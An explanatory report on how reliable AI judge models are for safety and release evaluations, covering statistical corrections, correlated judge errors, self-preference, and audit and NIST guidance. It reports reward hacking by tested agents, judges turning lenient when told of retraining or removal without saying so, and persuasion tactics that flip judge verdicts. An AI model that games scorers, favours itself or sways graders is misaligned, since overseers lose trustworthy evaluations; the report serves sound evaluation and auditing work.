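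The size of this error depends on Youden's J, which is Se + Sp − 1. The correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies any mistake in the error rates. In Fiedler's simulations, when J was 0.3 for one system and 0.6 for the other, correcting both with the same error rates was worse than not correcting them.

Fiedler then tested two judges on answers to MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. In biology, the judge Gemma 4 31B had a J of about 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3 12B but 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. When the analysis used the same judge error rates for both systems, one comparison ranked them in the wrong order, and its confidence interval made the wrong ranking look certain. In mathematics, the same judge's J was 0.64 for one system and 0.67 for the other, so using shared error rates was much less risky.

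Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference in J between systems, with confidence intervals. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, the team shouldn't use the same error rates for both. An interval that includes zero isn't enough to justify sharing them, since a small sample can hide a real difference. The check also needs labelled responses from every system, which uses up some of the labels that sharing was meant to save.

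A statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute can look for such differences during the evaluation itself. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, use Bayesian generalised linear models, which explain each score as a sum of separate effects:

underlying score = β₀ + β₁(grader) + β₂(tested system) + β₃(grader, tested system)

The model then converts the underlying score into probabilities for the grades on the actual scale. β₀ is the overall average. β₁ shows whether a grader is generally stricter or more lenient than the others, and β₂ shows how the tested systems compare. β₃ shows whether a grader favours a particular system, such as one from its own model family. A team can add terms for response length or individual questions. Because the method is Bayesian, it gives a range of plausible values for each effect.

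The framework can also separate consistent bias from random noise, which agreement statistics such as kappa can't do. In one example, agreement between people and automated graders was worse than chance. The model showed that the automated graders mostly scored lower than people by a consistent amount, and agreement rose substantially once the researchers removed that shift. A team can correct a consistent shift fairly easily, but fixing random disagreement usually requires changing the rubric or the judge.

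The examples in *Skewed Score* use simulated data, so they show how to detect these biases but not how common they are. The UK AI Security Institute's plain-language summary, *LLM judges on trial*, advises testing an automated grader for the specific task. For a release decision, the team would also have to work out how many false passes and false alarms the estimated effects would cause, because a half-point shift matters only if it moves a response across the cut-off.

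### Prediction-powered inference and the limit on savings

Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's harmful rate without estimates of its sensitivity or specificity. People label a random sample of the tested system's responses, and the team subtracts the judge's harmful rate on that sample from the human rate. It then adds the difference to the judge's rate on the large, unlabelled set. Suppose the judge flags 1.9 percent of 2,000 unlabelled responses. In a separate labelled sample of 1,000, people find 30 harmful responses and the judge flags 19. The difference is 1.1 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 3.0 percent.

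Dorner, Nastl and Hardt explain in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024) that this estimate is right on average however poor the judge is. But a poor judge makes it less precise, possibly less precise than an estimate from the human labels alone. A refined version therefore weights the judge's scores by how closely they follow the human labels, giving a useless judge zero weight.

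In Feng and colleagues' experiments, their procedure typically passed good systems less often than tests based on prediction-powered inference did. Its advantage is that it shows whether the judge's main problem is missed failures or false alarms.

Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the labelled sample has a different share of harmful responses from the test. The Rogan–Gladen correction avoids this bias as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. A team that has deliberately added harmful examples to its labelled set should therefore use the correction. A team with a random sample from the new system can use prediction-powered inference, which doesn't rely on old error rates.

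Neither approach removes the need for human labels, and Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how many a judge can save. They assume that every score is a pass or a fail, that people label a random sample, and that the judge can score any number of further responses. The estimate must be right on average, and the method can use only the scores, not a model of which prompts the judge finds hard. Under these assumptions, the judge can multiply the value of the human labels by at most:

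1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human labels. Dorner and colleagues consider a judge that is no better than the tested system. In a safety test, such a judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the system gives a safe response. Then ρ² is at most 0.5, so the multiplier is at most 2. With 1,000 human labels and unlimited judge scores, the team can do no better than it would with 2,000 human labels.

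This cap does not apply to the example grader, because it agrees with the labels 98.7 percent of the time, slightly more often than the system is safe (97 percent). But the general formula still allows a multiplier of only about 2.3. The grader also becomes less useful for showing that the system is safe as the system improves. If the developer reduced the system's harmful rate to 0.5 percent, the same grader's multiplier would fall to about 1.8.

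Dorner and colleagues also calculated the multiplier on a benchmark of multiple-choice questions and another of chatbot responses. It stayed below 2 except when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. The models they tested are now old, but the theorem applies to newer judges too.

A judge can exceed the cap when judging is much easier than the task itself, or when it outputs a probability instead of a simple verdict. However, the researchers prove a similar cap for prediction-powered inference with probabilities. Shen and colleagues' method falls outside the theorem because it allows some bias.

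Teams can also choose more carefully which responses people label. In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) draw 20 possible samples and pick the one in which the judge's agreement with other models is closest to its agreement with them on the full dataset. People then label only that sample. This method needed 32.5 percent fewer labels than random selection and was better at determining whether a judge met a preset reliability threshold. However, Unell and colleagues measured correlation and agreement between scores, so the reduction may not carry over to estimates of sensitivity or the rate of harmful responses.

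### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Two graders with the same accuracy can give opposite verdicts. Grader A is the one from the example. Grader B catches every harmful response but clears only 98.66 percent of harmless ones. Both are about 98.7 percent accurate on the system with a 3 percent harmful rate. The table shows their results for that system and for a safer one that is under the 2 percent limit.

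| True harmful rate | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.7 percent: rightly passes | 2.3 percent: wrongly fails |
| 3 percent | 1.9 percent: wrongly passes | 4.3 percent: rightly fails |

Dorner and colleagues prove that a grader's measured rate can be off by as much as the share of cases where it disagrees with the labels. If it agrees 98.7 percent of the time, the measured rate can be up to 1.3 percentage points too high or too low. Some proposals for certifying graders include a minimum accuracy level, but that doesn't rule out an error in either direction.

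The accuracy a grader needs also depends on the threshold, so a grader that is good enough for one release rule may be useless for another, even on the same prompts. Grader A would correctly fail a system with a true rate of 10 percent, because it would report about 6 percent. But if the limit were 0.1 percent, its false alarms alone would put a harmless system at the limit.

The base rate, meaning how common harmful responses are, matters too. Suppose a judge has equal sensitivity and specificity and can score unlimited responses. By Lee and colleagues' condition, when half the responses are harmful, the judge with their correction gives a more precise estimate than the human labels alone if both figures are above about 85 percent. When 2 percent are harmful, both must be above about 98 percent.

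The damage each error would do determines how much doubt a developer can accept. Suppose that releasing a system over the limit would do 50 times as much damage as delaying one under it. The developer should then release only if the chance that the system is over the limit is less than 1 in 51, or about 2 percent. If the two errors were equally damaging, the developer could release at any chance below 50 percent. The damage also depends on what happens after grading. If experts review every flagged response, a false alarm only adds some work, but a false pass does as much damage as before.

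## Whether the grader is independent of what it grades

A grader can be independent of the system it scores in three senses. A different company may have made it. It may make mistakes on different responses than other checks do. And the tested system may be unable to influence its verdicts. All three concern the software, and the independence of the people who check it is a separate matter.

A grader from a different maker may still lack the other kinds of independence. In the invented fraud test, the developer could replace its own judge model with a rival company's. If both companies trained their models on conversations in which safe replies tend to carry warnings, the rival's judge may also give the third response to prompt 212 a 0. The chatbot could then influence the new judge as easily as the old one, by opening with a warning. If its training rewarded replies with warnings, it will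 do this even without any plan to mislead the grader.

### The arithmetic of shared error

Suppose two graders each miss 10 percent of harmful outputs, and a response passes only if both clear it. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. If their errors are correlated, the share that both miss is:

m² + ρ·m(1 − m)

Here m is the share of harmful outputs that each grader misses, and ρ is the correlation between the graders' errors on those outputs. ρ is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when the graders always miss the same outputs. With a correlation of 0.5, the share that both miss is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5 percent. Of 1,000 harmful outputs, 55 get past both graders, while a team that assumed independence would expect only 10. The second grader is still useful, because one grader alone would miss 100.

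For larger panels, researchers often convert the average correlation into a number of "effective votes":

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine graders with an average correlation of 0.39 provide about as much evidence as 2.2 independent ones. Adding more graders with the same correlation could never raise this number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The number doesn't predict how often the majority will be right.

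### How often judges make the same mistakes

Recent judge models are accurate, but their errors overlap a lot. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for judges. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the correlation was 0.60, and their majority vote was right 68 percent of the time, no better than the 71 percent average for a single judge.

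Choosing judges from different companies did little to make their errors less correlated. On RewardBench, leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models.

Some of this overlap may come from wrong reference labels, because every judge that answers a mislabeled item correctly is marked wrong. If 5 percent of the labels were wrong and each judge independently made mistakes on 3 percent of pairs, the judges would appear about 92 percent accurate, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of 0.59. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors barely changed the correlation among ten weaker judges, but those judges made many more mistakes of their own. For very accurate judges, a team should have people recheck the items that every judge got "wrong" before concluding that the judges share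 a blind spot.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used more trustworthy labels, each the majority view of 100 people. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. They were worth 2.2 effective votes, compared with 5.8 for human annotators. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Across three datasets, the best single judge roughly matched or beat the panel. Kohli deliberately included many items that people disagree about, so the judges' errors might overlap less on clearer questions.

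A panel can be useful even if it has few effective votes. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling for online shopping, 21 judge configurations amounted to about 2.6 effective votes, but the panel still outperformed each of them. Error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so using judges from different makers did help in this case. These results vary enough that a team would need to measure how much its own judges' errors overlap on its own task.

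### Judges that favour their own family

A judge can also be more lenient towards its own outputs. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models write responses and judge one another's work. Two of their benchmarks use criteria that a program can check, such as whether a response contains no commas or whether code passes a test. This let them count how often a judge marked a criterion as met when the response had failed it.

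On the coding benchmark, most judges made this mistake more often with their own work. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to make it with its own code as with code from unrelated models. Such a high ratio is possible partly because GPT-5 made few mistakes overall, judging 97 percent of tests correctly. On the instruction-following benchmark, the ratios were much smaller, and only two were statistically significant. Pombal and colleagues found similar patterns when judges scored other models from their own family, so a developer doesn't avoid the problem by grading a new model with its previous one.

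A model that misunderstands a problem when it writes code may misunderstand it in the same way when it grades that code, even if it doesn't favour its own work. An objective rubric can't prevent that kind of error.

On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, self-preference changed scores by up to 10 points. GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points, but Llama 4 Maverick graded its own responses more harshly than those of unrelated models. These estimates are less certain than those for code because the reference verdicts came from a vote of five judge models.

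*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) also looked at medical answers. It compared the rank a judge gave its own answer with the rank outside judges gave the same answer, so better quality can't explain a difference between the two. On one dataset, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did. That included Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1 percent of judgments.

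### Telling a judge what its verdict will cause

Telling judges the consequences of their verdicts can make them more lenient. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Context Over Content* with 1,520 fixed responses to prompts from two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and WildGuard, and one chat-quality benchmark, MT-Bench. A quarter of the responses were good, a quarter subtly harmful or flawed, a quarter refusals and a quarter overtly harmful.

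Three judge models scored every response under four system prompts, making 18,240 judgments. The baseline prompt mentioned no consequences. The second added that models with consistently low scores would be retrained, and the third added that models with low safety scores would be permanently removed from service. The fourth said that models with high safety scores would be deployed to millions of users.

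The clearest effect was on the subtly harmful HarmBench responses. The table shows the percentage that each judge marked unsafe.

| Judge | Baseline | Retraining | Removal | Wider deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 34.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 33.1 | 26.0 | 30.8 | 23.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 31.3 |

A change of this size could matter near a threshold. If the example grader's sensitivity fell by the same proportion as DeepSeek-R1's detection rate did under the retraining prompt, it would drop from 60 to about 47 percent. A system with a true harmful rate of 3 percent would then have a measured rate of 1.5 percent instead of 1.9.

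The effect was weaker elsewhere. On subtly harmful WildGuard responses, the changes ranged from a fall of 6.5 percentage points to a rise of 2.4. Across the two safety benchmarks, 46 of the 72 comparisons moved towards leniency, 16 towards strictness, and 10 didn't change. Gupta and colleagues report average falls of 2.2 to 3.5 points for each combination of judge and consequence, but averaging their detailed results gives 0.3 to 2.6.

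The judges also may not have been reacting to the consequences themselves. Gupta and colleagues expected the deployment prompt to make judges stricter, but it mostly made them more lenient. Perhaps any remark about an important evaluation has this effect. A control prompt with a similar remark but no consequences would help settle this, but the study didn't include one.

Gupta and colleagues found no sign of the shift in the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, the only one of the three judges that produces it. They searched that reasoning for terms about retraining, removal, deployment or what was at stake, and report no matches in 4,560 judgments. A judge that behaves like this fails the standard in *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Ghahroodi and colleagues, 2026), under which a judge should ignore irrelevant context and its explanation should reflect what drove the decision.

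However, a keyword search can miss paraphrases. It is also odd that ordinary words on the list, such as "production" and "consequence", never appeared even by accident in thousands of passages about harmful requests. Someone should repeat the check with human readers. The study also covered only three open-weight judges, so it doesn't show how large the effect is in the leading models of late 2026.

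### Verdicts that change under pushback

Most judge models give one verdict and never receive an objection, but a developer could let the tested system, or someone acting for it, appeal. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested how nine judges respond to such appeals on 14 tasks covering safety, toxicity, the detection of AI-written text and political answers. It introduced the "Wiggle Framework", which defines a wiggle as a substantial change from the judge's first verdict.

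Repeating the question, or changing it in trivial ways, altered only 2 to 9 percent of verdicts. The researchers then challenged each verdict for up to ten turns. On yes-or-no scales, falsely claiming that three independent reviewers disagreed with the verdict reversed it in 25 to 71 percent of cases, depending on the task.

A second model that adapted its arguments to the conversation was more effective, changing 62 to 91 percent of verdicts according to the study, again depending on the task. The study's turn-by-turn figures are lower, with about 55 percent of yes-or-no verdicts and 45 percent of five-point ratings changed after ten turns.

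Depending on the kind of pressure, 56 to 70 percent of the changes in verdict moved away from the correct label. This suggests that pushback rarely helped judges find their mistakes, though not necessarily that the arguments favoured wrong answers. If a judge is right 65 percent of the time and reverses yes-or-no verdicts at random, 65 percent of the reversals will be from right to wrong.

The researchers chose borderline items, which raised some of the rates. On an ordinary sample from one safety dataset, the share of verdicts changed by scripted pushback was 5 to 13 percentage points lower, but the adaptive persuader was just as effective. The study has no human comparison, so it doesn't show whether people would change their verdicts less often.

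Judges from a different company than the persuader were not consistently harder to sway here either. As a persuader, Claude 4.6 Opus changed 70 percent of its own verdicts and 47 percent of those from other companies' judges, while Grok 4.1 Reasoning changed 19 percent of its own and 36 percent of those from other companies' judges.

*Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) found a similar weakness in two older judges, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which compared 100 pairs of responses. When challenged with an argument for the response they had rejected, the judges reversed 49 percent of their decisions, and 64 percent of those reversals were harmful. Appeals to the authority of outside experts worked best.

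In a second test, Dutta and Moharir chose which response to argue for without regard to the judges' first verdict. The judges ended up preferring that response no more often than they did after a neutral request to reconsider. So pushback can make a verdict unreliable without giving the challenger much control over the result.

### Systems that exploit the scorer

An agent can also influence its score by finding a shortcut in the task or the grader, so that it gets credit without doing the work the evaluation was meant to measure. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) calls this reward hacking. Program tests are vulnerable too, because an agent that can see or change part of the test environment may pass without solving the problem.

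METR's estimates of "time horizons" show how much human review can change a result. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The tasks mostly involve software, and a program can check the results. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours. Human review found that some of the model's successes came from reward hacking, and discounting them cut the estimate to about 6 hours. If a developer had set a limit of eight hours, the review would have moved the estimate from above the limit to below it.

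METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR checks its scores. METR runs each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers then decide which scores to change. An evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. The reviewers examine only flagged runs, so an unflagged shortcut still counts as a success.

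The lower figure may understate the model's capability, because it counts every run in which the model cheated as a failure, even though the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. In a dangerous-capability test, this can produce a false pass.

The choice of how to count cheating mattered even more for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those runs, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement. It still judged the model to be below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, based partly on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in capabilities. Although METR is an outside evaluator and used its own task suite, the model could still influence its score by cheating.

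### The case against letting AI grade AI

These findings can support an argument that AI should not grade AI for release:

1. A release check should catch harmful behaviour that the developer's training and other tests have missed.
2. Judge models share mistakes with one another and with the systems they grade, so they will tend to miss some of the same behaviour.
3. Tested systems can influence judge models' verdicts.
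4. Neither the verdicts nor the judges' stated reasoning reliably reveals these errors.
5. Therefore, people should grade any test that decides a release.

There is good evidence that automated graders share mistakes with the models they grade, although how much depends on the task and the models. People also share mistakes. Three engineers reviewed each task in SWE-bench Verified, and dozens of faulty tasks still passed review.

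Tested systems can influence judges, but some kinds of influence are easy to prevent. An evaluation team can leave out information about what will follow from a verdict and refuse to let anyone argue with the judge. But the judge has to read the tested system's response, so the system always has some influence.

The weakest step in the argument is concluding that judge models should be banned because they make errors that their own output doesn't reveal. A team can find such errors by comparing the verdicts with human labels. A ban also wouldn't stop reward hacking, since METR's tasks have results that a program can check without a judge model. And people may not have time to grade everything, particularly when an outside evaluator has a model for four days. The argument does support the narrower rule that a judge model's pass shouldn't count towards release until people have measured the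 judge's errors on responses from the system being released.

### What mixed panels, blinding and human samples can fix

Mixed panels can reduce shared error if their members fail in different ways. Hossain and colleagues got more independent evidence by mixing strong and weak judges than by mixing judges from different companies. Adding five small open-weight models to six leading ones raised the panel from 1.9 to 3.8 effective votes on RewardBench, and its accuracy from 90.0 to 91.5 percent. But a panel of just GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3 percent, so the most independent panel wasn't the most accurate. On the safety dataset, the mixed panel scored 71.3 percent and the three-model panel scored 68.0.

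Pombal and colleagues found that a vote across five model families reduced self-preference without eliminating it. In Kohli's tests, established methods of combining votes recovered at most 11 percent of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even with access to the correct answers.

A team could instead treat a response as harmful if any judge flags it, which catches more harmful responses but adds false alarms. If two judges each wrongly flag 1 percent of harmless responses, and rarely the same ones, together they flag almost 2 percent of them, about as much as the example release rule allows.

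Disagreement within a panel can help people choose which verdicts to review. In *Jagged Judges*, a narrow majority among the nine judges was the best simple sign that a verdict would change under pressure. But people who review only disagreements will miss the errors that all the judges share. In Kohli's main test, 29 of the 319 unanimous verdicts were wrong.

Blinding a judge means withholding information it doesn't need. Leaving any mention of retraining, removal or release out of the prompt has no downside, and it eliminates the influence that Gupta and colleagues tested. The judge may still be able to tell from the questions that it is part of a safety test, and their experiment didn't measure the effect of this.

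Hiding which model wrote a response does much less, removing only about 8 percent of the self-preference in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*. The judges seemed to favour the style or content of their own output, which a team can't hide without changing what it is testing. For agents, the team also has to use computer security, rather than the prompt, to keep the grader's code and stored answers out of reach.

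People can find a grader's errors, whatever their cause, by checking a sample of its verdicts against the responses themselves. Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small set of trusted labels, about 100 for some of their methods, to estimate how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. When harm is rare, a random sample of that size contains too few harmful responses to estimate how many a judge misses.

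The sample must also include responses that the grader cleared, because people who check only flagged responses will find none of the harmful ones it missed. In the earlier example, the grader cleared about 1,960 responses, of which about 24 were harmful. If people checked 200 of the cleared responses at random, they would find two or three of the harmful ones on average, with about a 7 percent chance of finding none.

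## What an audit of a grader would examine

An audit is an examination against stated criteria by someone who did not do the original work. An audit of a grader includes comparing its verdicts with human labels, among other checks. Debugging, validation and replication also involve checking a grader, but none of them can replace an audit.

Debugging a test while building it fixes individual faults but doesn't show how many remain. For example, Dubois and colleagues built a scanner that used a model to find refusals in their Cybench runs. The model sometimes carried on with the security task instead of grading the transcript, so they clarified the context in the prompt.

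The team that built a grader can validate it by gathering evidence that it is fit for one stated use. For the refusal scanner, a researcher on the project labelled the validation transcripts, on the grounds that refusals are fairly easy to recognise. An auditor would have someone else relabel at least some of them.

In a replication, another team repeats the evaluation to see whether it gets the same result. If that team uses the same grader, it will probably repeat the grader's mistakes. A second run of the invented fraud test could easily produce 2.0 percent again, with prompt 212 still passing.

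In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety evaluations on the other's public models, which OpenAI described as the first exercise of its kind. This put each company's models through unfamiliar tests, which is different from examining the graders behind that company's own scores.

### Fixing the claim and the versions

An auditor starts with the claim that the score is meant to support. The claim that a chatbot failed 2.0 percent of these 400 prompts requires only correct scoring, but the claim that it rarely helps fraudsters also requires prompts that resemble what fraudsters ask. The post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually don't explain why their results indicate safety. If the developer hasn't stated its claim, the auditor should get it in writing before looking at the scores, so that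 the developer can't choose a claim to fit the audit's findings.

OpenAI distinguishes three kinds of claim in its playbook for outside evaluators: what a model can do when testers draw out its best performance, how well safeguards resist attack, and how systems compare under equivalent conditions. The auditor needs to know which kind of claim is at issue because that determines which errors are false passes.

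The auditor should also set the grader's pass mark in advance, for example by requiring it to catch at least 90 percent of harmful responses. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends a similar precaution for evaluations, called preregistration, in which a team approves its experiments and a draft report before it receives the model.

Next, the auditor records which versions produced the score. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6, including some without harmlessness training. In the model's system card, Anthropic says that many of the dangerous-capability results come from whichever snapshot scored highest. A score listed under a model's name may therefore belong to a version the public never gets.

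The grading components also need version records. The Network asks evaluators to number the versions of each evaluation and to record the model version, provider, exact code and scoring settings. It warns that different providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, which applies to judge models as well as tested ones. Dubois and colleagues advise revalidating the whole scanner setup whenever the underlying model changes.

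Sometimes the original judge model is no longer available. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a US civil rights group, tested whether language models steer homebuyers by race. Its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) calls the risk that a provider withdraws the judge model a significant operational challenge. An auditor can still compare a withdrawn judge's stored verdicts with the responses it graded, but can't run new tests on it.

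The auditor should also find out how the team developed the final rubric. Teams often revise a rubric after reading early responses, and the Network asks them to document each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. The team should measure final agreement on responses that did not prompt the revisions, because a rubric can fit the earlier examples well and do worse on new ones. The Network calls tuning and testing on the same examples one of the most common and consequential mistakes in drawing out a model's capabilities.

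### Sampling and blind relabelling

The Network asks evaluators to validate judge models against human judgments on a representative sample. When harm is rare, though, such a sample contains few harmful responses.

Dubois and colleagues recommend stratified sampling, which divides the responses into groups and draws from each. The groups should cover passes and fails, every score in the rubric, and cases where the grader's confidence was low or its score was close to the cut-off.

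In the earlier test of 2,000 responses, the grader flagged 38 and cleared 1,962. Suppose a second scanner, set to be oversensitive, marks 200 of the cleared responses as suspicious. The auditor then has experts label all 38 flagged responses, 100 of the 200 suspicious ones and 200 of the remaining 1,762.

| Group | Responses | Labelled | Found harmful | Estimated harmful in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
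| Flagged | 38 | 38 | 36 | 36 |
| Cleared, suspicious | 200 | 100 | 10 | 20 |
| Cleared, other | 1,762 | 200 | 0 | 0 |

Each harmful response in the suspicious sample counts twice because the experts labelled only half of that group. The grader therefore caught an estimated 36 of 56 harmful responses, or 64 percent. Without this weighting, the figure would be 36 of 46, or 78 percent, which is too high. Although the experts found no harmful responses in the last group, it could plausibly contain up to about 25, and that many would reduce the grader's sensitivity to about 44 percent.

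The experts should label the responses without seeing the grader's verdicts or knowing what result the auditor expects. The auditor should also shuffle the responses, because if all the flagged ones come first, the experts may guess why.

An audit would also examine the labellers' expertise. In a small preliminary pilot, RAND found that its best single-rubric grader did as well as non-experts, and in some cases better. If that holds more widely, non-experts may be no more reliable than the grader they are supposed to check.

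*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes how teams usually reduce several human ratings of each item to one "gold" label, even when the criteria allow more than one reading. An auditor can instead ask experts to mark every score the rubric allows. If a response could fairly get a 1 or a 2, counting a grader's 1 as an error would blame the grader for a flaw in the rubric.

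### Errors by category, altered responses and logs

One pair of overall error rates can hide a serious weakness. Suppose 30 of the 60 harmful responses in the test concern fake invoices and the other 30 concern fraud against relatives. A grader that catches 27 of the first set and 9 of the second has a sensitivity of 60 percent overall but only 30 percent for fraud against relatives. If the next version of the chatbot gets worse at that kind of fraud, the grader will miss most of the change.

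Small categories limit what an auditor can conclude. If a category has ten harmful examples and the grader catches eight, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 49 to 94 percent. The auditor may need to collect or write more examples for the categories that matter most.

Perturbation tests can then show why the grader makes particular errors. On prompt 212, the auditor would delete the opening warning from the third response and have the judge score it again. If the score changes from 0 to 2, the warning probably caused the false pass. The auditor can also add a warning to harmful responses that the judge scored correctly and see how many now pass. The Judge Reliability Harness automates some edits of this kind.

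For a blinding test, the auditor removes details such as the developer's name or any mention of a release. In both kinds of test, the auditor should also have the grader score the unaltered responses several times, because its verdicts vary between runs. If 3 percent of verdicts change on a plain rerun and 4 percent change after an edit, the edit accounts for little of the change. But even a few changed verdicts can matter. If a model has 38 flags and the limit is 40, two more would block its release.

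Logs can reveal errors that don't show up in the scores. The Network recommends keeping task logs, which record what the tested model did, and judge logs, which record how the judge assessed it. An auditor might find that the judge sometimes refused to score a response and that the software stored the missing verdict as 0. In the fraud test, 0 means the tested model refused, so each missing verdict would count as a pass, possibly a false one.

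Judges also sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript. Dubois and colleagues suggest making the judge cite the relevant lines, which also makes its verdict quicker to check. For task logs, they recommend looking at successful runs that were suspiciously short, and at models that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. In either case, the model may have found a shortcut.

### Recomputing and reporting the result

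The auditor then recomputes the headline result from the individual scores, using the developer's rule for combining them. In the worked example, the release rule blocks a system with 40 or more harmful responses in 2,000. The experts found 46, or 2.3 percent, so the system fails on this test even if every unlabelled response is harmless. The weighted estimate is 2.8 percent. A claim about future users would need the wider uncertainty range described earlier.

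Grading errors may distort other figures more than the headline score. In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University report errors in the answers used to grade τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. An agent that solved a task and was confident about it could look overconfident because the answer key was wrong. When the researchers used a subset of tasks without the known errors, almost every agent scored better at predicting its own success. An auditor should therefore recompute every figure the developer relies on.

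The audit report should give the claim, the versions, the sampling method, both error rates with their uncertainty, and the recomputed result. It should also list anything the auditor asked for and didn't get. OpenAI recommends that evaluators who disqualify apparent successes report which ones and how much the result depends on that judgment.

The developer then has to correct the score. It can rerun the affected items, change their scores by hand or withdraw the result. If the fault is in the rubric, earlier models cleared under the same rubric may need rescoring too.

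### Rescoring Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, contains a public example of such a correction. The company improved its cheating-detection software and ran it on results it had already published. One of the affected benchmarks was BrowseComp, which tests how well a model finds information on the web.

The new software found three more unintended solutions in the best single-agent run. Anthropic marked them wrong without rerunning the questions, and the score fell from 83.97 to 83.73 percent. In the multi-agent test, where several copies of the model work together, the software flagged 11 unintended solutions. Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran those questions. The model still answered eight of them correctly, and the score fell from 86.81 to 86.57 percent.

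The company therefore used two different rules. Each question is worth about 0.08 percentage points, so marking all 11 multi-agent answers wrong would have reduced that score to about 85.9 percent and the advantage of using several agents from 2.8 points to 2.2. Rerunning gives a better estimate of what the model can do without the leaks, while marking the answers wrong takes less work and gives a lower bound.

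The changelog records the date, the old and new scores, the reason for the change and which configurations Anthropic rechecked. For the single-agent test, the company rechecked only the best-scoring configuration, so similar errors may remain in the others. The changelog gives no estimate of how many unintended solutions the improved software still misses. A search for cheating looks only for undeserved successes, so it won't find correct answers that the grader rejected. In a dangerous-capability test, those rejections are the false passes, because they make the model look less capable than it is.

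These changes were tiny, and BrowseComp is not a safety test, but three more flags would have put the system in the worked example over its limit.

### What current guidance covers

NIST released a draft of NIST AI 800-2 in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. It does not appear to have published a final version by early December. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says the draft's practices are voluntary and mainly for technical staff. They cover choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. According to the Princeton researchers, the draft focuses on what models can do, though it notes that many of its practices also apply to properties such as robustness. The draft recommends debugging evaluations, qualifying claims and, as an emerging practice, releasing transcripts.

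The Princeton researchers object that the draft treats repeated runs as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and they want repetition to be a basic requirement. In their study of 14 models, they ran each task five times. Two models can have the same average score even though one always fails the same tasks and the other fails different tasks each time. Their evidence concerns the tested systems, but an auditor has the same reason to rerun a judge.

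NFHA and the seventeen other groups that signed its letter want human review, attempts to break the system and field testing in high-stakes areas, as well as automated benchmarks. In NFHA's housing test, manual checks of the raw data found invented content and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed. The groups also ask NIST to recommend what to do when an evaluation finds harm. A measurement guide could reasonably leave the release decision to others, but guidance on what to do with a score whose grader turns out to be faulty would help.

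The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) says that evaluation results are increasingly used for certification, legal compliance and insurance, so people without technical training rely on them. The group wants NIST's guidance to address those readers and to treat behavioural safety as a separate area of evaluation.

NIST has since published other drafts. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes one from August that gives organisations a four-stage method for designing their own assessments. In late November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced another on uplift, which is how much an AI system adds to what a person could do without it.

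The Network finished its guide in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide is more specific about graders than most guidance. The Network asks evaluators to validate the grader against human judgments, check it for bias, consider using several judges or rubrics, and decide explicitly whether automated grading suits the task.

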